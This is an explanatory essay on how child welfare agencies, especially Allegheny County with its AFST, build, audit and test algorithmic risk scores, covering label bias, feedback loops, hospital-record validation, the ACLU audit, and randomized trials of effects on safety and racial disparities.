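Statisticians often correct for a selected sample by giving more weight to the investigated calls that most resemble the uninvestigated ones. This doesn't work for a kind of call that screeners never investigate, because the sample contains no such calls to reweight. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed relying on the screeners' judgment in these cases. They trained a model to predict the screeners' decisions, found the calls with less than a 5 percent predicted chance of being screened in, and added them to the training data as cases without a placement.

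They tested the idea on Allegheny County's calls from 2010 to 2014. In a partly artificial version of the data, they assumed that screeners had investigated only the most obvious cases and had been right to close the rest. A model trained only on the investigated calls then did badly on the calls that screeners had confidently closed, and the added cases largely fixed this. In the real data, the ordinary model already predicted fairly low risk for the calls that screeners were almost certain to close, and the added cases did not change its overall accuracy. Few calls were that certain to be closed, because screeners had investigated nearly every kind of call at least some of the time.

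This is reassuring about one version of the problem, but the method treats the screeners' consistent decisions as correct, so it can't detect a bias they all share. It also doesn't help with facts that screeners hear but the database lacks, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge.

Training on every record regardless of the agency's decision would cause a different error, since a child might look safe because an earlier intervention had worked. Analysts who leave model design to an AI system may well make this mistake. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models to write prediction code for child welfare and other settings. Without guidance, none of the six models tested in August accounted for past decisions in the child welfare task, and the five newer models added in September did so in 23 percent of answers. With explicit instructions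 on the target and the method, nearly all the answers accounted for them.

### Can the scores reinforce themselves?

A *feedback loop* occurs when a model's scores change the records that later train or feed the model. A high score makes an investigation more likely. An investigator may find a problem that nobody would otherwise have noticed, and the agency may place the child. That placement becomes a training case, from which the next version learns to score similar families as high-risk. The investigation also adds to the family's record, so the next call about the same child may get a higher score.

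Version 2's training data could not contain this effect, because the outcomes ended on July 31, 2016, just before the county began using the AFST. Any version trained on later records could reflect it. The county tries to limit the loop by withholding the score after screening. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees it. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so they have little chance to discuss it. A high score therefore can't directly influence an investigator's judgment of whether a home is dangerous, though it still affects which homes investigators visit.

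The loop is also weaker because Version 2 learned from the *rate* of placement among investigated children, and investigating more families of a certain type does not by itself raise that rate. If the additional families are safer than the earlier ones, the rate should fall and the next version should give families of that type lower scores. The loop is stronger if investigation leads to supervision and supervision leads to removals that would not otherwise have happened. It can also operate through the predictors, since past contact counts toward future scores whatever the investigator found.

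Before the launch, the county asked the philosopher Tim Dare and the social work scholar Eileen Gambrill to review the tool's ethics. In their analysis, published in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), they accept that racial disparities in the data are "potentially reinforcing". They compare the AFST with predictive policing, in which police stop young Black men more often, find more offenses as a result, and use those records to justify more stops. They argue that child welfare is different because a high score leads to a home visit meant to establish the real risk and help the family, whereas a stop and search is not designed to prevent future stops.

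Their argument depends on how investigations work. If investigators reliably clear families whose risk the model has overestimated, those families still go through an intrusive visit, but the errors don't enter the training data as placements. The errors do spread if investigators tend to confirm the suspicion that brought them there. Dare and Gambrill recognized this danger and asked for training against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes.

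### Checking the scores against hospital records

The developers raised the concern that a model trained on placements might predict how the system responds rather than the danger to the child. To test this, they matched the county's referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. Hospital staff don't decide who enters foster care, so a link between high scores and injuries would be evidence that the scores partly reflect danger to the child.

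The first comparison used Version 1's placement scores. Of the 64,371 children in the referrals, about a quarter had visited the hospital's emergency department or stayed there as patients. Among children with a score of 20, 3.14 percent had a hospital record of a physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those with a score of 1. The figures for accidental falls were much closer, 5.25 and 3.79 percent. If high-scoring families just went to the hospital more often, falls should have differed as much as assaults. But the comparison used each child's highest score and counted injuries from before the call as well as after it, so some injuries may have prompted the calls that produced the scores.

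For Version 2, the developers also reported injuries after the referral. They compared high-risk referrals, which had a score above 17 and at least one child aged 16 or younger, with all others. About a quarter of referrals were high-risk. The results are *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio of 1 means that the two groups have the same odds. If 2 percent of the other children had an abusive injury, an odds ratio of 1.46 would mean that about 2.9 percent of children in the high-risk group had one.

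| Hospital visit after the referral | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Cancer serves as a *placebo test* because maltreatment does not cause childhood cancer. A link between cancer and the scores would suggest that the model was picking up something else, such as how often a family uses this hospital. For all children together, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.95 to 1.61, which is consistent with no link. Allegheny County's report concludes that the tool identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only".

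That conclusion is too strong for non-Black children. Their odds ratio for cancer is 1.68, with an interval from 1.16 to 2.43, which is higher than their odds ratio for abusive injury. Cancer is rare, so this may be a chance result among several comparisons. In San Diego, Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* reports no relationship between a similar model's risk levels and hospital visits unrelated to maltreatment. Still, the placebo test failed for one of the two groups in Allegheny County, and the county's report does not explain why.

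The scores were also less closely linked to injuries among Black children. One possible reason is that removal decisions match the actual danger less closely for these children, so a model trained on removals learns less about that danger. Another is that doctors diagnose abuse differently by race: Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that physicians are more likely to report possible abuse in a Black child and to miss it in a white one. But biased diagnosis is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap is just as clear for injuries of every kind, which don't require a doctor to decide whether anyone abused the child.

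In 2020, Vaithianathan and colleagues published a hospital study of 47,305 children in *JAMA Pediatrics*. They compared the 5 percent of children with the highest scores with the half who had the lowest. The rate of hospital visits for any injury was 14.5 per 100 children in the high-scoring group and 4.9 in the low-scoring group. For injuries from abuse the rates were 2.0 and 0.2, and for suicide and self-harm 1.0 and 0.1. They found no association between the scores and cancer. These differences are much larger than the odds ratios above, partly because the study compared only the two ends of the scale.

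The developers also checked the models against deaths and near-deaths, which were too rare to train on. In Version 2, each additional point on the score was associated with about 0.07 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 children. Version 1 had done less well on individual cases. The developers could calculate a placement score for 18 of the calls that came before a death or near-death, and only half of those calls scored 15 or higher.

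These results are good evidence that the AFST does more than reproduce the agency's habits. Children with high scores are hurt more often, so P(harm) in the formula above tends to rise with the score. The true relationship could be stronger than it appears in the hospital data if the agency's help prevented some injuries among high-scoring children.

But the results can't show how much of a high score comes from danger and how much from a family's greater chance of removal at the same level of danger. Scores and injuries could be strongly correlated in a county that included both invented families, as long as most other families' scores followed the danger to their children. A more direct test would compare families with the same score. If the model overestimates the danger in closely watched families, their children should have fewer injuries than other children with that score.

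Hospital records also cover only a small part of what the agency acts on. In the highest-scoring group, about 2 in 100 children had a hospital visit for an injury from abuse, while more than half of the investigated children with a score of 20 entered foster care. Most of these placements must have had other causes, such as neglect. The first hospital comparison included only 13 children who came in because of abandonment or neglect and had a score from the two years before their visit. Their average score was high, at about 17, but 13 cases are very few for the kind of maltreatment that makes up most of the agency's work.

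## What do records of past contact with the agency measure?

The AFST's predictors have much the same problem as its target outcome. A county record that a mother was once treated for depression exists only if she had some difficulty, accepted help, and got it from a provider whose records reach the county. The record depends partly on her health and partly on how much she deals with public agencies. Likewise, a record of an earlier hotline call depends on someone's decision to call, and a record of a night in jail depends on a police officer's decision to make an arrest.

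### Who leaves a record

Families who rely on public services leave more records because the county's data warehouse mostly collects from publicly run or funded programs. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) lists 21 data sources for the original AFST, including publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment. Hello Baby's developers recognized that privately insured treatment leaves no such record. In the Associated Press's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), Bruce Noel, who oversaw the county's call screeners, acknowledged that he expected people in public systems to get higher scores than, for example, white middle-class people who have less to do with those systems.

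An invented example shows how this can cause errors in a model. A county has 1,000 parents, half on Medicaid and half with private insurance. In each group, 20 percent have been treated for depression. Depression does not affect whether a child enters foster care. For other reasons, 10 percent of the parents on Medicaid and 4 percent of those with private insurance have a child placed in foster care.

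The county holds treatment records for only the 100 treated parents on Medicaid, and 10 percent of them have a child placed. Among the other 900 parents, 40 of the 400 on Medicaid and 20 of the 500 with private insurance have a child placed, or 6.7 percent overall. Parents with a treatment record are therefore 50 percent more likely to have a child placed, although neither depression nor treatment has any effect. A model that also included Medicaid enrollment could avoid this error by comparing Medicaid parents with one another. Version 2 of the AFST had only partial information about enrollment, such as whether Medicaid paid for the child's birth.

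Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, told the Associated Press that her team was considering adding private insurance data to include more information about better-off families. The records would then cover families of different incomes more evenly, but the county would be collecting health information on many more people.

Some families have so few records that the AFST can't score them. About 10 percent of calls went unscored in April 2017, because the county used the tool only when its records held more than basic demographic facts about someone named in the call. While Version 1 was in use, screeners sent investigators to 23 percent of unscored calls, compared with 31 percent of calls with low scores and 41 percent of all calls. The unscored families may well have been safer, or the allegations milder. But a family with no records may also have problems that no official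 has noticed yet.

One agency's contact with a family can also create a record at another. *Moms of Black Newborns Often Flagged to Police Over Drug Use Claims* (Walter, 2026) reported 14,000 cases in which child welfare agencies referred Black families to law enforcement over allegations the agencies had not confirmed. Such allegations often begin with an unreliable hospital drug test. If the police then book the mother into jail, a model that uses both child welfare and jail records will count the same test twice.

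Still, past contact does predict harm. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services defends using earlier reports, substantiated or not, by citing their predictive power. Some support comes from an unpublished study of a San Diego County model that used only child protection records, described in Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023). Children in the top 10 percent of scores had medical visits for officially recorded maltreatment at roughly five times the rate of children in the bottom half. Repeated reports may reflect real danger that no investigator managed to prove, but a family may also have several reports because a school, a clinic and a hostile neighbor are all watching it.

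### One score for a whole household

*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, is the most detailed outside study of how the AFST uses such records. The county gave the auditors de-identified records of calls from 2010 to 2014 with roughly 800 variables, nearly the same data the developers used to build Version 2. It also gave them the weights for several versions of the tool and three months of scores from early 2021.

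The auditors mostly studied the model the county was using in July 2021, a slightly updated Version 2 that they call V2.1. The county had moved to Version 3 by the time they published. They didn't have the data to repeat the analysis on Version 3, but they believed it still had several of the design choices they criticized.

The model scores each child separately but is designed to show the screener only the highest score in the household or, at the extremes, a label with no number. The auditors imagine a call about a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings aged 10 and 15 who score 10 and 18. Because one child scores at least 18 and at least one is under 16, the household falls under the "high-risk protocol", and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. The screener sees the label but not the alleged victim's score of 5.

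Using the highest score also makes high-risk labels more common. By design, about 15 percent of children score 18 or above. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of three children would score that high would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 percent. Siblings share parents and much of their history, so the real figure is lower. Even so, Allegheny County put 24 percent of all calls in the high-risk category under Version 2.

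When the auditors looked at individual children, Black and non-Black families received all but the lowest and highest scores at similar rates. Under the household rule, the tool labeled 33 percent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of non-Black households. The auditors followed the county's practice of counting a household as Black if the records listed anyone on the call as Black. Household size did not explain the gap, since Black households had higher average scores than non-Black households with the same number of children. Supervisors could still decide against investigating a household the tool labeled high-risk.

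There are good reasons to consider every child on a call. The county required staff to assess them all before it had the AFST, and a parent who is dangerous to a teenager may also be dangerous to the teenager's little sister. But if the teenager scores 18 mainly because of his own time on juvenile probation, the score is weak evidence about how his parents treat his five-year-old sister.

A screener could take this into account if she saw all three scores and the reasons for them. The Colorado tool's sample screen in *Better Together* already shows part of this, listing three children's scores as 16, 15 and 17 and emphasizing the 17. Allegheny County could do the same without changing the model or losing accuracy.

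The household rule also affects how well the tool appears to work. The developers measured accuracy child by child. When the auditors measured it in ways closer to how the county uses the tool, they sometimes found a lower AUC and more false positives.

### What the model loses without some of the records

The auditors also retrained the model without certain groups of variables, starting with juvenile probation, where they found some of the largest racial differences. Someone had a juvenile probation record in 27 percent of Black households and 9 percent of non-Black households. Without these variables, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one placed and one unplaced child, the new model gave the placed child the higher score in about two fewer pairs. The share of households with a probation history that were labeled high-risk also fell by more than 10 percent.

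The auditors then removed all the behavioral health variables, and the AUC again barely changed. V2.1 used three of these variables: whether the alleged victim had any history of services, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how many days had passed since a parent last used services. The auditors found people who were identical on every input except the alleged perpetrator's history. Those with the history scored between zero and three points higher. Three points are enough to move a child from 15 to 18, which is in the high-risk group. According to the audit, Version 3 restored diagnoses of mental and behavioral disorders, which Version 2 had dropped.

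Critics consider this disability discrimination. Traci LaLiberte, a University of Minnesota expert on child welfare and disability, told Ho and Burke that there is no evidence that parents with disabilities harm their children at higher rates (*Not magic*, 2023). The Justice Department looked into whether the AFST discriminated against these parents. The county replied that the data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need more support (Ho and Burke, *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare*, 2023). Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers, told ABA Journal that she knew of no risk assessment tool, manual or computerized, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*).

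LaLiberte and the county could both be right. Courts may remove children more readily from parents with disabilities, so a disability could predict placement without predicting harm.

The deleted records may still be related to placement, even though removing them changed AUC only slightly. The records overlap, so if developers delete probation records, the retrained model can recover much of the same information from jail bookings and child welfare history. Developers can therefore remove any one group of records with little loss in AUC, but the overlap also limits how much the removal changes families' scores. Because AUC averages over all pairs of children, it could change only slightly even if the model's accuracy changed more among the highest-scoring children, whom the county most wants to find.

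The audit also provides little evidence of how much accuracy depends on child welfare history. The auditors' published tests removed probation, behavioral health and a group of permanent markers discussed below, but kept the family's earlier reports, case openings and placements. Removing those would probably reduce accuracy much more, since such records supplied most of the Colorado tool's predictive power.

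Staff can still open a record that developers drop from the model. Allegheny County calculated that before the AFST, when screeners searched the records by hand, they screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. The model defined these risk groups, so the figures partly depend on the model's accuracy. But the groups had very different outcomes. If the agency investigated, about half of the highest-risk children were placed within two years, compared with 1 percent of the lowest-risk children. If developers remove a useful record, a screener may rely on her memory of the family or on whichever file she happens to open.

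### Records that a family can't change

Finally, the auditors object to what they call "ever-in" variables, such as whether a parent has ever been in the county jail. They write that families with such markers are "forever seen as riskier to their children". A parent who has since had treatment, found work and stayed out of trouble for twenty years is still recorded as having been in the jail, even if the arrest never led to a conviction. Sixty-five percent of Black households and 40 percent of non-Black households included at least one person who had been in the jail.

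Child Welfare Monitor replies that whether parents can control a factor has nothing to do with its relevance to a child's risk. This is correct as a point about prediction. Nobody wants screeners to ignore a baby's age, for example, even though she can't change it. But the auditors are mainly concerned with *recourse*, a person's ability to find out why a system judged her as it did and to change the result. A parent can lack that ability even when the variables used are predictive.

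Removing the ever-in variables barely lowered the tool's AUC, from 0.739 to 0.737, but it also reduced racial disparity only slightly. In calls with records for five or more people, the full tool recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of non-Black households, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the ever-in variables, the gap was 15.6 points.

The county also doesn't keep all of the data forever. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that state rules require it to delete unfounded reports after a year and 120 days, and that the AFST can't use them after that. Many of the other variables cover only recent periods, so a family's score can fall as its troubles recede. Not every public record raises the score. In Version 1, receiving benefits such as food stamps lowered it for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families who did not receive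 them.

Staff have nevertheless worried that the scores rely too heavily on the past. In an early evaluation of the AFST, screeners who lacked confidence in it said that it couldn't allow for improvement, for example when services were already helping a family. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found a similar complaint in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Workers who disagreed with a score attributed the difference to the algorithm's emphasis on historical data and its failure to account for context. These explanations may partly be after-the-fact justifications, but the workers did identify information that the models lack.

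The county doesn't seem to have answered the audit publicly. The auditors asked it for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. A county spokesman did not answer detailed questions from Ho and Burke about the ACLU's criticisms. An older county web page links to replies to an earlier Associated Press article and to the writer Virginia Eubanks, but not to any reply to the audit. The county's 2024 review of research on the AFST does not cite the audit.

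Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) comes closest to an answer, though it predates the audit. In it, the county agreed with its ethics reviewers that the tool was more accurate than existing decisions, so not using it would itself raise serious ethical issues. This is a reasonable defense of having a model, but it gives little support for including the particular variables that the auditors removed, because the model was almost as accurate without them.

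### How refusing a service can raise a score

Some risk tools use records of events, such as jail bookings. Others use a caseworker's opinion of how a parent responded to the agency. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022), Saxena and colleagues examined one such tool, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM). They say more than 30 states have adopted it. During an investigation, the caseworker rates the family on a list of risk factors and gives an overall risk rating from 0 to 5. The caseworker also writes casenotes, a narrative record of the case.

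The study reused data on 2,000 Washington State cases. An earlier research team had read the casenotes and turned the risks described in them into numbers. Saxena and colleagues looked for clear contradictions between the notes and the workers' ratings, where the notes described a risk that the worker had rated "no risk", or where the notes described no risk and the rating was moderate or higher.

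| Risk factor | Risk in notes, but rated "no risk" | No risk in notes, but rated moderate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home environment | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic stress or hardship | 27.2% | not given |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Caregiver doesn't recognize the problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Child unable to protect self | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The notes aren't necessarily right when they disagree with the ratings. A worker might write them later, after learning more or forgetting something. Some contradictions may also not be mistakes. A baby can never protect itself, so a worker might give that item a high risk rating even in a safe home. Still, workers often described poverty and bad housing in their notes but recorded no such risk on the form. A model trained only on the ratings would miss many of these hardships.

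The study then used the ratings to predict the overall risk to the child. Among the factors that raised the predicted risk, "cooperation with agency" had the largest effect, with an odds ratio of 1.52 per point. If a worker rates one parent three points worse than another on cooperation and everything else is equal, the odds of a high-risk classification are about 3.5 times as high for the first parent (1.52³). A 20 percent chance would become about 47 percent.

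A caseworker's rating of a parent's cooperation measures the parent's response to an intervention rather than whether the intervention works, as Saxena and colleagues point out. Suppose one mother turns down a parenting class because it meets during her shift at work, and another turns down the same class because she doesn't want anyone to see her child's bruises. Both could be rated as cooperating poorly, and a model would then raise both scores by the same amount. The ratings would be the same even if the class had never helped anyone. The rating also attributes cooperation to the parent, though it depends partly on the caseworker. Studies that Saxena and colleagues cite link families' engagement to workers' skills, such as listening and solving problems together.

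Workers' ratings of a parent's cooperation had correlations of 0.5 or more with several of their other judgments of the parent, including parenting skills, nurturance and protection of the child. Uncooperative parents may be worse at these things, or workers who find a parent difficult may give that parent lower ratings on all of them.

The regression appears to predict the caseworker's own overall risk rating, not later abuse. The result therefore shows that workers who considered a parent uncooperative also tended to consider the child at risk, but not whether they were right. Some of the other weights are odd, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single number in the model. For example, a worse rating of one caretaker for "deviant arousal" went with lower overall risk.

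Refusing help can be a warning sign, particularly when a parent won't let a worker see the child, and the study cites research linking families' engagement to whether abuse recurs. A model should therefore take refusals into account, but it also needs data on the reason for each refusal and whether the service was useful.

The AFST has no item for cooperation, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services criticizes manual tools because their subjective items can bias an assessment. But a caseworker's opinion can still influence the AFST indirectly. If a worker opens a case because a mother seemed hostile, the opening later enters the model as a fact about the family, without the worker's reason.

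## What happens when agencies use these scores?

Even with gaps in the records and a narrow set of predictors, a model's scores might help hurried hotline staff make better decisions than they would alone. This is the best argument for the existing tools. A model's accuracy on past cases can't show whether the scores help, because staff may ignore a good score or follow a bad one. Researchers have to compare what happens to children when staff see a score with what happens when they don't.

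### Are children safer?

The best evidence on safety comes from a randomized trial in a large Colorado county, described in *Better Together*. From November 2020 to March 2022, the economists Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households to have their scores either shown to the screening team or hidden from it. Households that were reported again kept their assignment. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Teams of about five people discussed each referral and wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

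Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records and combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into a "harm index". The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score. The *p*-value was 0.046, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 5 percent of the time if the tool had no effect. For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children whom the agency placed in foster care than for other children.

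| Kind of hospital visit | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

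All six rates fell, but none of the individual changes is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval for injuries runs from about a 43 percent reduction to about a 2 percent increase. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index that combines them. Other ways of combining the outcomes gave similar results, though the result for a simple count of visits was weaker (*p* = 0.10). Grimon and Mills detected no effect on new reports or removals, but their trial was too small to reliably detect even a 15 percent change in removals.

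The trial is fairly good evidence that the tool modestly reduced harm by changing which children teams investigated. Teams with the tool investigated more of the children who later had the worst hospital records and fewer of those who stayed healthy. Unexpectedly, they did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring families more often.

Notes from the teams' discussions suggest an explanation. Teams that saw a score talked more about matters the model did not cover well, such as who lived in the home and what had changed recently. Because the score summarized the family's history, they may have had more time to think about the current allegation, which the model did not use at all. Grimon and Mills also estimated that teams with the tool probably did better than the model would have done alone. The trial did not test this directly, because letting the model decide was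 neither legal nor practical.

A second trial, in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, tested a score at a later stage, during investigations. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomized whether supervisors received the score, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. With the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. There were also fewer new maltreatment referrals, which may mean that the agency prevented some maltreatment. But a child in foster care is less likely to be the subject of a new report about the parents, so fewer referrals are weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries.

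Allegheny County has never run such a trial of the AFST, so evaluators there have had to compare different periods. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University evaluated the tool for the county twice. Their 2019 evaluation used an interrupted time series, a method for detecting a sudden change in an outcome's level or trend when a policy begins. *Better Together* summarizes the research on the AFST, including this evaluation, as showing that racial disparities narrowed but the effects on children's welfare were less clear.

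Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, studied the later LASSO version. They compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016, before the county had any tool, with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. All were in the mostly neglect-related referrals that staff are free to screen out. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, they found that:

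- staff screened in about 2 percentage points more children, nearly all of them in the high-risk group;
- the chance of a new referral within 180 days fell by 1.2 points for children whom staff had screened in and by 1.4 points for those they had screened out;
- the chance of removal within 180 days fell by 2.7 points for screened-in children.

Abuse referrals provide a rough check, because the county has to investigate them whatever the score. Removals after these referrals also fell, by 1.5 points. If the same general trend affected both groups, only about 1.2 points of the 2.7-point drop could be due to the tool.

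Even that remainder may have other causes. More than three years separate the two periods, the county changed several policies along with the tool, and COVID-19 arrived partway through the second period. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say they can't fully separate these influences. The share of screened-in children whom the agency accepted for services also fell by 8 points, which is hard to explain by the tool alone. These children had higher average scores than before, so better screening should have raised the share. It fell after abuse referrals too, so a change in practice is probably part of the reason.

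Studies elsewhere have found smaller or more mixed effects. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) analyzed more than a million investigations in 121 counties that had introduced risk-scoring tools for use during investigations. It matched each investigation after the tool was introduced with similar earlier ones in the same county. Agencies confirmed maltreatment about 1 percent less often once they had the tools. Confirmations fell among Black, Hispanic and lower-risk children but rose among high-risk children, many of whose families received public assistance.

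Adopting a tool did not reduce the chance that an agency would confirm maltreatment again within a year, an outcome many of these tools are meant to prevent. But the agency itself decides what to confirm. If a score leads investigators to look more closely, they may confirm more maltreatment even as children become safer. The comparison also includes no counties without a tool, so it relies on statistical controls to account for other changes over time.

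In a large western county, software could display risk scores in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026) uses this unplanned difference to study about 130,000 records, each for one child in one referral. They report that teams with access to the scores screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of those they did screen in to a less intrusive assessment. The effects were small and faded with time, and the overall effect on screening was mostly not statistically significant. The county had no record of which session handled each referral before it adopted the tool, so the researchers could not check whether morning and afternoon decisions had followed the same trend.

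### Does the AFST widen or narrow the racial gap?

Critics fear that a model trained on unequal decisions will make them more unequal. Rittenhouse and colleagues tested this with 79,725 Allegheny County referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, all of them ones that staff could screen out. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how much two groups changed:

effect on the gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

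Before the county introduced the AFST, staff screened in referrals involving Black children at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than those involving white children. Afterward, the rate fell by about 4.0 points for referrals involving Black children and by 0.7 points for those involving white children, which narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. Among referrals with similar allegations, children and scores, the gap had been 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1.

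The gap in removals within three months had been 3.7 points and narrowed by 1.9. Something else in the county might have caused the change, so the researchers also used abuse referrals as a comparison group. That comparison gave a similar estimate of 1.7 points, but it was less certain (*p* between 0.05 and 0.10).

Most of the change in screening came from referrals with scores of 18 to 20, most of which fall under the high-risk protocol that makes investigation the default. The racial gap among these referrals narrowed by 6.0 points, or 65 percent. The default therefore probably mattered more than the information in the score. The gap across all referrals fell sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then partly reopened, but the narrowing among high-scoring referrals lasted.

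The narrower gap does not appear to have come from missing more Black children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a case as missed if a referral was screened out and a removal followed within six months. Such cases fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of referrals involving white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of those involving Black children. Screened-in referrals without a substantiated allegation also became 18 percent less common in both groups. These results are encouraging, but both measures depend on the agency's own later decisions. Two of the three researchers built the AFST, although the county did not commission the study.

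Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that screeners in the same county reduced racial disparities by overriding the tool, which seems to be the opposite result. Both findings can be right because the two studies use different baselines. As Rittenhouse and colleagues explain, Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with those the AFST would have made alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with decisions from before the county had a tool. The table shows how both findings could be true. Its first and last figures are close to Allegheny County's, and the middle one is invented.

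| Who decides | Gap between Black and white screening rates |
|---|---|
| Staff without the tool | 11 points |
| The tool without staff | 16 points |
| Staff with the tool | 8 points |

The gap is 3 points smaller when staff use the tool than when staff decide alone, and 8 points smaller than when the tool decides alone. An agency needs the first comparison to decide whether to adopt a tool, and the second to decide how freely staff may override it.

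If overrides reduce disparities, why did the gap narrow most where the county made overriding harder? The tool may affect the gap in two ways. Black families get high scores more often, as the ACLU's audit found, so following the scores everywhere would send investigators to more Black families. Screeners can reduce that disparity by overriding high scores. But among families with the same high score, a default leads staff to treat Black and white families more alike.

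Rittenhouse and colleagues call the tool-only comparison "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the AFST to work without people. This is a fair objection to judging the county's actual practice by that comparison. But each default moves the process a little closer to the tool-only case, so the comparison is useful to anyone considering stronger defaults.

The randomized trials found no sign that scores made racial disparities worse. Baron and colleagues found no evidence of wider disparities in Northampton County. In the Colorado trial's control group, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children with such scores. With the tool, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

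*Better Together* also reports that the tool reduced differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by about 50 to 80 percent, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four reductions together, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a problem with a software command.

Dalton, Allegheny County's human services director, told StateScoop that the data are biased but that the tools still help workers make "less biased decisions than gut alone". The evidence from her county mostly supports her claim, but it does not show that the scores themselves are unbiased.

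### What do workers do with a score?

Douglas County, Colorado, introduced its own tool in February 2019 in a year-long randomized trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Wildeman and three colleagues analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in which screening teams discussed 207 reports, some of which came with a score. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They reviewed the family's history and the new allegation, reached a view, and only then looked at the score, if there was one.

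When the score agreed with the workers' own judgment, they welcomed it and moved on. Middling scores frustrated them because their only options were to investigate or not. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of placement within two years, and even those with a 20, the top score, had only a 35 percent chance, so a 12 did not mean an even chance. The screen showed these percentages, but the workers discussed only the score. An agency could display the percentage more prominently and see whether staff find it more useful.

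When the teams disagreed with a score, they usually blamed the tool's reliance on history and its lack of context. The score could not reflect, for example, a recent divorce or a parent stopping medication. They also thought the tool gave certain facts too much weight. In one case the parents had been sober for two weeks, and the team guessed that the score was high "probably because of the alcohol". Workers also used information the model did not have, such as which callers they trusted, what help a family was already getting and which parent a child actually lived with.

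Some of these criticisms were right. The tool did not use the current report, so it could not take a new injury into account. Others were guesses, some of them wrong. Workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the Douglas County model did not use them. A worker who thinks the score already reflects a father's assault conviction may give the conviction too little weight in her own judgment. Some Douglas County workers admitted that they had not read the training materials, but the training had not covered the model's technical details. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) also described workers guessing at a model's logic.

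The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had screened out a sexual abuse allegation because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 prompted them to alert the colleagues handling that referral and propose a single investigation. Both changes seem reasonable on the facts, although the transcripts don't show what happened to the children.

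In these reports, teams were no more likely to investigate families with higher scores. Wildeman takes this as further evidence that the scores rarely changed decisions. But Grimon and Mills found a similarly flat relationship between scores and investigations in the larger Colorado county, where the tool seems to have reduced harm. Teams can use a score to organize a discussion without following it, and we wouldn't see that by comparing scores with decisions.

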